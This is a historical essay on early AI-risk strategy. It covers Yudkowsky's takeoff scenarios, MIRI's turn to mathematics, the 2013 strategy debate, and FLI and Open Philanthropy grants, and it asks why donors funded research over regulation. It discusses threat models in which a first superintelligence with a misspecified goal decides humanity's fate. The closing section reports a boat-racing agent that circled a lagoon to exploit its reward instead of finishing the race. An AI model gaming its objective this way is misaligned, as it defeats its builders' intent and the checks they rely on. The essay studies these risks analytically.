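| What AI turns out to be like | Who has to succeed | What law could do |
|---|---|---|
| The first AIs cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from the rest | Most builders | Make most builders more careful |
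| The first AIs cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of others | One team, with time to correct mistakes | Help institutions tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones |
| The first AI to pass some threshold determines what happens to everyone | One team, on its first try, before anyone else | Very little after the threshold |
| One AI can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Every builder, forever | Succeed only if nobody ever breaks it |

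In the first case, Yudkowsky suggested that legislation could require researchers to publish their plans for making their AIs friendly, or penalize researchers whose AIs cause damage. Such laws would not prevent every mistake, but they might be enough if most AIs turned out well. They would work only if somebody already knew how to build a friendly AI, so that other researchers could copy the method. He considered the last case hopeless, because people who keep dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

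Yudkowsky planned for the third case. He expected that an AI able to improve itself would probably make a sharp jump in intelligence, although he said he could not calculate this precisely. He compared this to humans, who were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms but ended up with all the technology. His plan leaves out legislation because he expected a fast takeoff in which the first machine determines the outcome. Goals are equally hard to specify in all four cases, so that difficulty does not explain the omission.

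Yudkowsky also argued that people who were unsure about the takeoff should prepare for a fast one. A strategy designed for slow-growing AI would fail catastrophically if the first machine jumped ahead. If there was no jump, people who had prepared for one could still use their technical work and switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly. This is a good reason to do some research in either case. But the switch would be harder than he made it sound, because he had just explained that majoritarian strategies take decades, and a group that waits for evidence of a slow takeoff before it starts campaigning may not have that long.

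Builders could also choose not to proceed. In a draft of the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is "not deadly, of itself", as long as the builders know that they don't know. Disaster comes when they wrongly believe that their AI will be friendly. He compared such researchers to alchemists, who expected a recipe to turn lead into gold without knowing why it would. By contrast, engineers who certify a bridge for 30-ton vehicles choose a design they understand and add a margin of safety. A rule against switching on an AI that its builders don't understand would fit this diagnosis well, but Yudkowsky would object that it has to bind every builder able to make the first machine.

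### Speeding up and slowing down

Bostrom had proposed a broader principle, *differential technological development*, in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, and he repeated it in *Superintelligence*. The principle is that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the date of any one of them.

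Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2045, but a reliable way to give it good goals wouldn't be found until 2055. Research that produced the method eleven years sooner would solve the problem, and so would laws that delayed superintelligence by eleven years. Finding the method six years sooner and delaying superintelligence by six years would also be enough. The principle therefore supports research and regulation equally.

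Yudkowsky wrote in his chapter that one group can speed up a desirable technology on its own, whereas slowing down a dangerous one is difficult and takes a majority, and stopping it altogether tends to require unanimity. A donor who accepts this will fund the protective technology rather than try to delay the dangerous one. Yudkowsky applied the same thinking to nanotechnology, which he wanted to arrive after Friendly AI because enormously powerful computers built from molecular parts might make AI easier to create without making it easier to give AI good goals.

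He had also considered raising human intelligence, so that smarter people could face the problem. He chose AI mainly because he didn't expect the biology to be ready in time. He treated government as an obstacle there, since he feared that regulatory agencies would not approve the experiments.

Later lists of options were similar. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on strategy, began with some examples of projects that people could support: a team to work on Friendly AI, research on how to confine an AI, publicity about the dangers, and Bostrom's differential technological development. The list was open-ended but didn't mention laws or treaties.

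### MIRI chooses mathematics

In early 2013, the Singularity Institute, newly renamed MIRI, spent dozens of hours planning and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. MIRI (2013) then announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and focus its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had already handed its rationality training to a separate organization and its annual conference to Singularity University.

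MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and thought the research centers at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with more prestige. MIRI still valued strategic research, the study of how AI will develop and what people can usefully do about it now. One staff member, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on this research. But good strategic research was "difficult to purchase", because few people had the necessary knowledge and much of the earlier analysis existed only in conversations.

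A mathematical problem was easier to share because a mathematician could understand a precise statement quickly and might work on it without caring whether it mattered to humanity. In November 2012, a workshop of four people produced a new result. When MIRI posted a draft of it, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented within hours. MIRI expected further workshops to cost only about $5,000 each.

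These are sensible reasons for a small charity, but they concern what money can buy and what academics will read. They also led MIRI away from the problem at the center of its own diagnosis. Value loading might depend on extrapolating human values, which MIRI classed as a philosophical problem too confusing for anyone to state clearly yet. MIRI gave mathematics priority over philosophy for the year because mathematical research was easier to buy and got more attention from academics. It hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones, as questions about information and probability had.

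One of the mathematical problems was the *Löbian obstacle*. It concerns a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the new version will behave well. To approve a successor that also acts on proofs, the machine would have to prove that what the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove, in general, that everything it proves is true. The machine may therefore be unable to approve a successor that reasons just as it does. The problem is how to keep a goal through self-modification, and it would arise even if someone had written down human values perfectly.

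### Five people discuss strategy

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of MIRI, met three people who had doubts about MIRI's plans. They were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI published a summary of their disagreements (MIRI, 2014) and an edited transcript of much of the conversation (MIRI, 2014).

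Karnofsky opened by recalling conversations in which the three of them had called MIRI's strategy bad. Yudkowsky replied that civilization did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI and that he didn't expect this to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". Its strategy was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems and to "find enough money to fund them".

Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing safety results to some arbitrary project that was about to destroy the world. He thought whoever used them would have to work from the beginning with far more concern than he saw in any existing AI project. The plan therefore depended on the builder's attitude, even though it was a plan to fund theory. Steinhardt pointed out that the more technical work researchers do, the later somebody can add safety to a system. Building safety in from the start requires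 less technical work but "much more outreach", because its advocates have to win over the builders early. MIRI believed in building safety in from the start, but it was cutting its public outreach.

Muehlhauser's reasons were more varied than Yudkowsky's. He thought MIRI needed to make technical progress because no one else would, and he expected to learn about strategy by trying to build the systems. He also thought technical problems attracted cleverer people, whom he could then interest in strategy. Some of the workshop participants were already joining a reading group he had started on the draft of *Superintelligence*.

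They also disagreed about the diagnosis. Yudkowsky's example was the machine that maximizes smiles, which pleases people only until it can produce smiley faces directly. Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible, and Amodei suggested that an AI that works well may also tend to be safe. Yudkowsky answered that a safe AI has to work, but an AI can work without being safe. An AI with a false belief can correct itself when its predictions fail, but nothing it observes will show it that its goal is wrong.

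Steinhardt thought commercial developers would have good reasons to learn how to give machines complicated goals. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general version of the problem. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. He added that if he had seen a gradual commercial route to machines that pursue humanity's extrapolated wishes, he would have set that problem aside. He had already partly done so because it was too difficult to work on. He guessed that 10 percent of the work would be finding the right rule for determining the machine's goals, and 90 percent would be making the rest of the AI good enough to keep that rule working as the AI improved itself.

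Yudkowsky also said he would be much more optimistic about civilization's ability to cope if AI caused a series of gradually growing disasters, so that people could "plot on neat charts" where things were heading. He expected no such warnings, because he thought the serious problems would begin only after an AI had started improving itself. His 2008 chapter gave the same condition, which concerns the speed of the takeoff.

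Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Karnofsky also suspected that people could best solve many of the problems later, with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky feared that there would be no time left by then, and doubted that anyone could make such tools both extremely helpful and safe. Someone could therefore accept that goals are hard to specify and still disagree with MIRI about when to do the research and how much help to expect from other people.

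### A survey that favored regulation

In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2013 MIRI technical report, Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville reviewed nearly every response people had proposed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of subjects. The survey covered measures by society, external constraints on machines and designs that would make machines safe from within.

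The survey describes many obstacles to regulating research. No clear line separates AGI from ordinary software, so it would be hard to define in law what is restricted. A single uncooperative country might cause a catastrophe, and restrictions in one place could encourage others to hurry. Researchers who see regulation as a nuisance may follow only the letter of the rules. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt had suggested that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", a visible achievement that shocks the public as the Soviet satellite did in 1957. Human-level AI might then arrive before diplomats could finish negotiating.

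Sotala and Yampolskiy still described themselves as "generally supportive of regulation", although they weren't sure what form would work best. Countries had successfully regulated many other technologies, and an arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. They thought the public would resist surveillance thorough enough to catch every secret project. But advanced research tends to need large investments, which governments might detect by less drastic means.

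Early writers rejected Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies. Its defenders had cited China, which gave up seafaring in the 1400s, and Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s. Neither country gave these up for good, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. The survey also includes a reply by the sociologist James Hughes to the precedent of biological weapons. Countries that renounced those weapons kept their peaceful biotechnology, such as vaccine research, but nobody could draw a clear line between the AGI research to keep and the AGI research to stop.

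The journal version, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), lists regulation among the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, it favors machines that learn human values and machines with humanlike designs. Sotala and Yampolskiy also say people often forget that any proposal needs a way to ensure that most or nearly all AGIs, not just some, are safe or cannot do much harm. A research breakthrough wouldn't ensure this unless its discoverers built a machine that could restrain all the others, or something made other builders adopt the method.

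Sotala and Yampolskiy also explained why research should begin before AGI is close, using asteroids as a comparison. People think asteroid impacts are worth studying, even though a fairly high estimate of one civilization-threatening impact every hundred thousand years implies only about a 0.1 percent chance per century. AGI within a century seemed considerably more likely, and nobody knew which sciences would have to advance, or how far, to make it safe.

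### The argument in five premises

No single text sets out the whole case for paying for research instead of pressing for regulation. Assembled from these sources, it has five premises:

1. Nobody knows how to give a very capable machine a safe goal.
2. A regulator cannot make builders use a solution that nobody has.
3. Takeoff will be fast, and the first machine to get through it will decide the outcome.
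4. Building that machine takes insight more than hardware, so governments cannot easily find the people who are doing it.
5. Money for research is easier to get than treaties.

The table shows what happens to the case if one premise is false and the others are true.

| False premise | Conclusion that fails | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to give the machine a safe goal | The world needs special research on goals | Builders could use existing methods |
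| A regulator cannot require a missing solution | Research has to come before useful rules | Officials could set an effective standard now |
| Takeoff is fast and the first machine decides | Laws will come too late | Legislators could learn from early accidents and correct their rules |
| AI needs insight more than hardware | Governments cannot enforce a ban or a treaty | Inspectors could look for large computers |
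| Money is easier to get than treaties | Donors should put research first | A political campaign might achieve more for the same effort |

Regulators don't know how to make AI safe, but they could still restrict it. Officials who license medicines don't know how to make a particular drug safe either, but they can forbid its sale until the manufacturer shows that it is. A similar rule for AI would forbid developers to build a very capable machine until they could show that its goal was safe. If tests cannot reveal a bad goal, as Bostrom argued, this rule would amount to a ban until the problem was solved. Whether the ban would work depends on how fast takeoff is and whether governments can find secret projects.

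Some people who took the subject seriously disputed the fast takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson debated it at length with Yudkowsky, and MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Hanson thought AGI might make the economy double in months instead of years, but he mainly saw this as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. Doubling in months would be very fast for a legislature, but if no single machine decided the outcome, a law that reached most machines would still be useful.

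Early experience could also mislead people about the speed of an AI takeoff. Suppose a project needs 100 months of human thought, and machines can do their share of it in almost no time. When machines can do half of the thinking, the project takes 50 months, which looks manageable, but when they can do 99 percent, it takes one month. Sotala and Yampolskiy used this kind of reasoning to warn that a takeoff might be gradual for years and then become abrupt. If so, lawmakers would have some time to prepare, but they would have to act before the danger was obvious.

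The premise about insight and hardware is a prediction about engineering. If one clever idea and an ordinary computer are enough, a ban faces the inspection problem that Shulman and Armstrong described. If the machine needs enormous computing power, a government can look for the buildings, electricity use and orders for chips, which come from a small number of very expensive factories. The hardware required doesn't affect whether the machine's goal is right, so a machine with a badly written objective would be equally dangerous in either case, but much easier to prevent if it needed enormous computing power.

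Yudkowsky compared money and politics by how hard it is to get started with each. Suppose a group has a 50 percent chance of raising a hundred million dollars, the money has a 10 percent chance of producing a solution, and there is a 50 percent chance that the first builder uses it. The plan then has a 2.5 percent chance of success. A campaign with a 5 percent chance of winning a treaty does equally well if the treaty has an even chance of working, even though the money is ten times easier to get. These figures are invented, and nobody had reliable ones for any of the steps. Karnofsky and Amodei were also already more hopeful than Yudkowsky about getting people to act.

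In June 2013, Muehlhauser argued on MIRI's website that Friendly AI research might be an especially efficient way to do good. In a footnote, he gave a version of the argument suggested by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who did not necessarily endorse it. According to this version, the future of humanity is, to a first approximation, all that matters, and it depends more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else. There is therefore, on this view, a strong presumption in favor of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way, and so in favor of Friendly AI research, which is the most promising way to do that.

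Muehlhauser wrote that the claim about the most promising route seemed to him "the most dubious part of the argument" and the least explored in the literature. The possible competitors he named were research on strategy, better forecasting of technology, improvements to science in general, and the spread of rationality and effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He added "many others" but didn't name regulation. MIRI later turned to policy, and readers of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) questioned the move.

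Muehlhauser also feared that the world's elites would take the problem seriously only when AI was a few decades away, when it would be especially hard to develop the mathematics in time. This is a good reason to fund research before the public demands it, even if laws might work. If nobody knows how to give a powerful machine a safe goal, somebody has to find out before anyone can safely build one. Regulation could still help, since a law that delayed the machine would give researchers more time.

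## What did donors pay for, and what else explains their choice?

Before 2015, hardly anyone gave money to prevent an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy surveyed the field that year and reported that MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had roughly $1 million a year for all its subjects. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, more than four times the two organizations' combined annual funding. The grants that the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy made over the next few years are a better guide to their thinking than essays alone, because they had to choose what to fund.

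### The open letter

In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and the institute, paid for the whole conference. The conference produced a document on research priorities and an open letter, which more than 8,600 people signed that year. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the signatories included the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company, and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and did not ask for laws.

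When the institute invited applications for Musk's money, it listed four topics in computer science: verification (whether engineers built a system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (keeping intruders out), and control (letting people direct a system once it is running). Goal misspecification falls under one of the four, validity. The institute also wanted work on who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm, whether to ban some autonomous weapons, and how a society with few jobs could flourish.

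Open Philanthropy did not know how many signatories believed that people might lose control of advanced AI, but it saw a reason to act either way. If they believed it, many experts took the danger seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were not examining it. The second possibility is a fair argument for funding research, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

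### Thirty-seven grants

About 300 applicants asked for $105 million. The institute had planned from the start to favor technical work. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research center on existential risk that Musk advised, announced in January that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists all 37 grants. They add up to $6.7 million, a little less than the $7.1 million the institute announced. The table sorts them by title.

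| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% |
| A center for AI strategy and policy | 1 | $1.50 million | 22% |
| Strategy, forecasting and research ethics | 4 | $0.39 million | 6% |
| Law, weapons policy and economics | 3 | $0.33 million | 5% |
| Conferences and training | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, a $200,000 project on AI threats to the financial system counts as technical here, but moving it would not change the overall breakdown much.

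By far the largest grant, more than a fifth of the money, went to Bostrom for the center. The institute wanted such a center to compare possible policies, from industry guidelines to mandatory regulations, and to forecast how AI would develop under each. Bostrom had made the best-known argument about misspecified goals, but this grant was for studying what governments and others should do. The next largest, $342,727, went to Russell for work on aligning machines with human values. Excluding Bostrom's grant, law, weapons policy and economics received about 6 percent of the money.

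Even the technical money went mainly to problems other than goals. Nine of the 25 technical grants, worth about $1.7 million, have titles about values, ethics, motivation, human interests or human oversight. Most of the others funded work such as proving that software is correct, detecting failures and getting systems to explain their decisions. That work would be useful on almost any account of what might go wrong with AI.

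The legal scholars and strategists in the round could work from the same explanation of the danger. Peter Asaro of the New School received $116,974 to study liability and regulation. He told a reporter, in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*, that AIs would be "largely indifferent to us" and could do great harm if people designed them badly. Seth Baum received $100,000 to model the ways people might build superintelligence. His example of a useful action was for governments to require researchers to build in safety measures.

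### Open Philanthropy's two dangers

Open Philanthropy's 2015 report opens with two examples of how advanced AI could do harm. Somebody might use it as a weapon or a tool of social control, or somebody might create an extremely powerful agent with values "misaligned with humanity's interests". The report gives the second much more space, retelling Bostrom's paperclip story and another in which an AI, told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing hardware. Like Russell, it attributes the harm to the flawed goal, not to any misunderstanding by the machine.

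But Open Philanthropy thought misuse might be just as important. Its adviser Dario Amodei suggested that a country could automate the management of its military, and that rivals who expected this might stop trusting nuclear deterrence. He thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks, and one of the hardest to do anything about. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not concentrated on it.

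The report acknowledged reasons for doubt. Losing control would seem to require a machine that models the world and picks whichever action scores highest, and people might first build useful AI that works differently. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from strong amateur level to beating every human.

For all these dangers, the report lists three things that a philanthropist could fund: technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education related to either. It has a separate passage on regulation, which treats it mostly as something that might go wrong. Because people understood neither the risks nor the policy options well, Open Philanthropy wrote, "advocating for regulation would be premature". It worried that even funding research might bring on unwarranted rules by drawing attention to the subject, but guessed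 that the opposite was more likely, for these reasons:

- Careful study of the options would make unnecessary regulation less likely.
- If governments were going to regulate AI anyway, study would help them do it better.
- If computer scientists seemed to be taking the risks seriously, other people would see less need for rules.

The first two reasons are about getting good laws, but the third, which is the most revealing, would apply whether or not the laws were good. Computer scientists might appear to have the problem under control long before they did.

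The reasoning in this passage doesn't depend on goals being hard to specify. Open Philanthropy said the same about regulation for every danger it discussed, including deliberate misuse by governments, so its diagnosis can't be the whole reason for its choice.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grant round. Musk had capped his share at $6 million, paid at $2 million a year, and without Open Philanthropy's money several promising projects would have gone unfunded. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy called the round the first formal competition in the field and said it wanted academics who applied to feel that applying had been worth their time. It again listed counterproductive regulation among its reservations.

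A year and a half later, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. It counted six projects on policy or strategy and thought it probably would not have funded any of them directly, though it had not evaluated them in depth. It had also become more worried that some academics would describe research they already planned to do as AI safety work.

Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of these years came with a seat on the recipient's board. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, more than four times the value of all 37 earlier grants combined. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other member oversaw its safety and governance work. According to Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support*, most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI itself. The post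 *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes Karnofsky's later explanation that the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with governance "at a crucial early time in their development".

Open Philanthropy was paying here for influence over a company, which does not fit a choice between funding research and pressing for laws. Paying for such influence makes sense only if it matters who builds the machine and how they behave. This was the largest early payment by a donor who took the argument about goals seriously, and it was meant to affect the conduct of one developer. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, made in October 2017.

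### Studying policy and campaigning for it

Donors paid for policy research, at Bostrom's center and elsewhere, but hardly paid for any attempt to get a particular law passed. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes a 2017 gift of $1,536,222 for meetings, research and two fellows for three years. In the 2015 round, the closest thing to funding for a law was $69,000 for a one-day summit on AI and the future of work. According to Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the organizers chose Washington so that policymakers would come, and they wanted to put the future of work "on the national agenda".

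Technical work also suited donors who wanted to compare their options numerically. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* describes a mathematical model of how funding produces progress on safety. Such a model can represent a better method of training machines fairly easily, but the effect of work on strategy or ethics is hard to quantify, even if that work is vital. MIRI had found in 2013 that good strategic research was hard to buy, and it may have been just as hard to evaluate.

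### What each explanation predicts

The early writers had strategic arguments for putting research first, but donors may have acted for other reasons. The table lists seven explanations for their choice and the evidence that would favor each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| The argument about goals | Donors concentrate on goals, and ask for laws against dangers that somebody intends |
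| No company was close enough to regulate | Donors say it is too soon, and turn to law as AI improves |
| Donors wanted to keep the goodwill of AI researchers | Donors ask for restrictions only when researchers want them too |
| Donors had ties to the technology industry | Donors without such ties choose differently |
| Donors distrusted government | The same donors avoid politics on other subjects |
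| The law limits lobbying by charities | Donors lobby up to the limit, or complain about it |
| Ideology | People outside certain movements reject the diagnosis, and people inside them won't consider leaving the machine unbuilt |

Musk supported both regulation and research within a few months. In October 2014, at a symposium at MIT, he compared developing AI to summoning a demon and said he was increasingly inclined to favor "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". In January 2015 he paid for research. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post inviting applications, says *Superintelligence* was part of his motive. He accepted the diagnosis and also wanted regulation, so it would be hard to attribute his gift to distrust of government. He still wanted regulation in 2017, when he urged American state governors to act before something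 went wrong with AI.

Musk said he made the gift because leading AI researchers were saying that safety was important, and he agreed with them. They had just signed a letter asking for research, and an institute was ready to distribute the money. Nobody was offering him a comparable campaign for oversight. This may partly explain his choice, since a donor can only fund what somebody is prepared to do, and the early writers had spent a decade preparing to do research.

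### A ban on weapons

In the same year, the Future of Life Institute did campaign for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. It launched an open letter with Russell, the computer scientist Toby Walsh and others. By the end of 2015 the letter had more than 22,000 signatures, over 3,000 of them from researchers in AI and robotics.

This is a good comparison because the same institute, with the same donors and legal status, called for a ban on one kind of AI and for research on another. Neither charity law nor a general distrust of government stopped it from calling for the ban.

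The contrast fits the argument about goals. An army that deploys a weapon to kill people has not misspecified its goal, and no discovery about values would help, but a ban might. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's report mentions advocacy once in its list of questions for later, as a way to reduce misuse and not in connection with machines that escape control.

But weapons differed from superintelligence in other ways. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, so they had something definite to ban. Thousands of AI researchers wanted the ban, so the institute lost no goodwill by asking for it. And software companies earned little from weapons at the time, so a ban would have cost them little. The comparison is evidence against two of the explanations in the table, but we can't use it to choose among the argument about goals, the lack of a company to regulate, the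 wish for goodwill and the ties to industry.

### Too early for a law

The donors' plainest explanation for their choice was that there was nothing yet to regulate. Open Philanthropy thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. An official who wanted to regulate superintelligence in 2015 would have had no machine to inspect and no test to require.

Open Philanthropy also cited a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. It treated this as a reason to start research immediately, but not to start campaigning. One can defend the distinction, because starting research too early wastes money, whereas a law passed too early may forbid the wrong thing and be hard to repeal. But Yudkowsky had warned that political movements take decades, and if so, delaying a campaign was also risky.

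Later events fit this explanation, since many people who held the same diagnosis turned to law after companies had built far more capable systems. But AI researchers also became more worried in those years, so the wish for goodwill would predict the turn to law just as well.

### Keeping the researchers on side

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives an insider's account of why people who feared AI so rarely considered slowing it down. Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a forecasting project that had received $49,310 in the 2015 round. Some of the reasons she had heard also appear in the early writing, such as the arms race and the difficulty of coordinating the whole world. Others concerned relationships with the people who build AI. Pushing for slower progress would mean "defecting" against them, though many were friends of those working on safety and their friendship might help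 get companies to take safety seriously.

In 2015, keeping the goodwill of AI researchers was close to official strategy. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* argues that catastrophe was likely if AI research continued on its current course, and much less likely if the field made alignment one of its main concerns. If avoiding catastrophe depends on AI researchers changing what they work on, a donor who antagonizes them makes that change harder to achieve. Goodwill is therefore more a part of the strategic argument for funding research than a rival to it.

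Grace also listed motives that people might be less willing to defend. Someone who expects AI to bring very long and happy lives may not want to die just before it arrives. People who love technology dislike sounding like Luddites. Figuring out how minds work is fascinating, and trying to stop somebody else's project is unpleasant. Grace admitted seeing only one corner of a large community, and wrote in 2022 about attitudes that had formed over many years. This account therefore cannot show how common each motive was.

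Grace also complained of a double standard, in which people who were willing to attempt a machine of perfect goodness dismissed coordination as too ambitious. Grace suspected them of assuming that a regulation is worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. If ten projects each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, and the average wait is five and a half years. A law that stops only eight of them cuts the yearly chance to about 4 percent and lengthens the average wait to 25 years, and researchers could do a great deal in the extra time.

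The early writers would answer that the two remaining projects might speed up once the other eight had gone, and might be the most reckless of the ten. That is a serious objection in an arms race. But restraint is common with other technologies, even when there is money to be made. Grace's examples include human cloning, which hardly any country pursues despite the lack of a detailed worldwide agreement, and vaccines against strep A, which US regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. The vaccine example also shows that excessive caution can do harm.

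### Donors, governments and charity law

Nearly all the early money came from people who had grown rich in technology. Musk and Tallinn had both invested in DeepMind, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to OpenAI. When it announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

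Such people might find it easier to picture the danger as a hard engineering problem than as misconduct by companies like their own. Almost no donors without such ties were interested in superintelligence, so the two groups can't be compared. The best available comparison is with donors who had the same ties but a different concern. In 2017, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network, set up by the founder of eBay and his wife, each committed $10 million to a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, according to a notice reposted by Granted AI. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* lists the fund's subjects as the quality of information, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. The fund was also concerned with bias against underserved groups. Technology donors were evidently willing to fund work on governance when the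 harm had recognizable victims, though most of the fund's first round of money went to two universities.

Distrust of government explains less of Open Philanthropy's choice than its remarks about regulation might suggest. In the same years, it paid for political campaigns on other subjects where it thought it knew what to ask for, including criminal justice and the Federal Reserve's interest rates.

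American law limits lobbying by charities only loosely. A charity that receives tax-deductible gifts may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work. If it chooses to be judged by its spending, it can put 20 percent of its first $500,000 and 15 percent of the next $500,000 into lobbying, or $175,000 if it spends $1 million a year. Private foundations face stricter rules, but they can give general support to charities that lobby. Open Philanthropy didn't mention these limits in its discussion of regulation, and there is little sign that they held back anyone working on superintelligence.

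### Ideology and a small circle

Two 2024 papers in the journal *First Monday* look for an explanation in the people involved and their beliefs. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that grew out of effective altruism, the study of existential risk and *longtermism*, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities both recruit people and produce knowledge, so the community keeps confirming its own view of what matters.

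The early grants give them some support, because the people involved formed a small circle in which one view about what was worth funding could spread widely. Tallinn donated to MIRI and helped found both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge center. Luke Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to work for Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, whose design for a value-learning machine Bostrom had taken up, helped run the Future of Life Institute's grants and then took charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI.

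But Open Philanthropy counted only eight of the 37 grants as going to people or groups within the effective altruism community. Most of the recipients were established academics who had made their careers outside that community, such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State. Any new field also needs forums, prizes and people who know one another. Their existence is a reason to check the community's claims with outsiders, who may still find the claims sound.

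Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence through these movements to 20th-century eugenics. They argue that talk of "safe" general intelligence lets companies evade responsibility for the harm they do now, and that nobody can test a system for safety if its purpose is undefined. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

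When the acronym began to circulate in 2023, the sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it lumps together movements with different politics, some of them on the left, and treats them as a conspiracy. The diagnosis also did not come only from these movements. Wiener warned about misstated purposes in 1960 without belonging to any of them, and Russell came to the problem from mainstream computer science. Whether a theorem about incomplete objectives is correct does not depend on who finds it appealing.

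Ideology better explains why so few early writers concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence. Max More and Ray Kurzweil, who rejected Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, were leading transhumanists, and Yudkowsky's institute began by trying to build an advanced AI. People who hoped that superintelligence would cure diseases and end aging had a strong reason to look for a safe way to make it. Gebru and Torres, who did not share that hope, concluded that people should not build one, although their point about testing is close to Bostrom's view that a superintelligence could pass every test and still be dangerous.

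## Have the AI systems built since then borne the diagnosis out?

The diagnosis makes four claims, any of which could be true without the others: that machines that optimize will exploit gaps in their objectives, that human values are hard to convey to a machine, that the machine will pursue the objective its makers write, and that careful builders face these difficulties as well as hasty ones. When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, no machine was capable enough to test these claims properly. Most of the evidence since then comes from *language models*. Companies train these models to predict text, using enormous amounts of it, and then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

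### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the lab trained with reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

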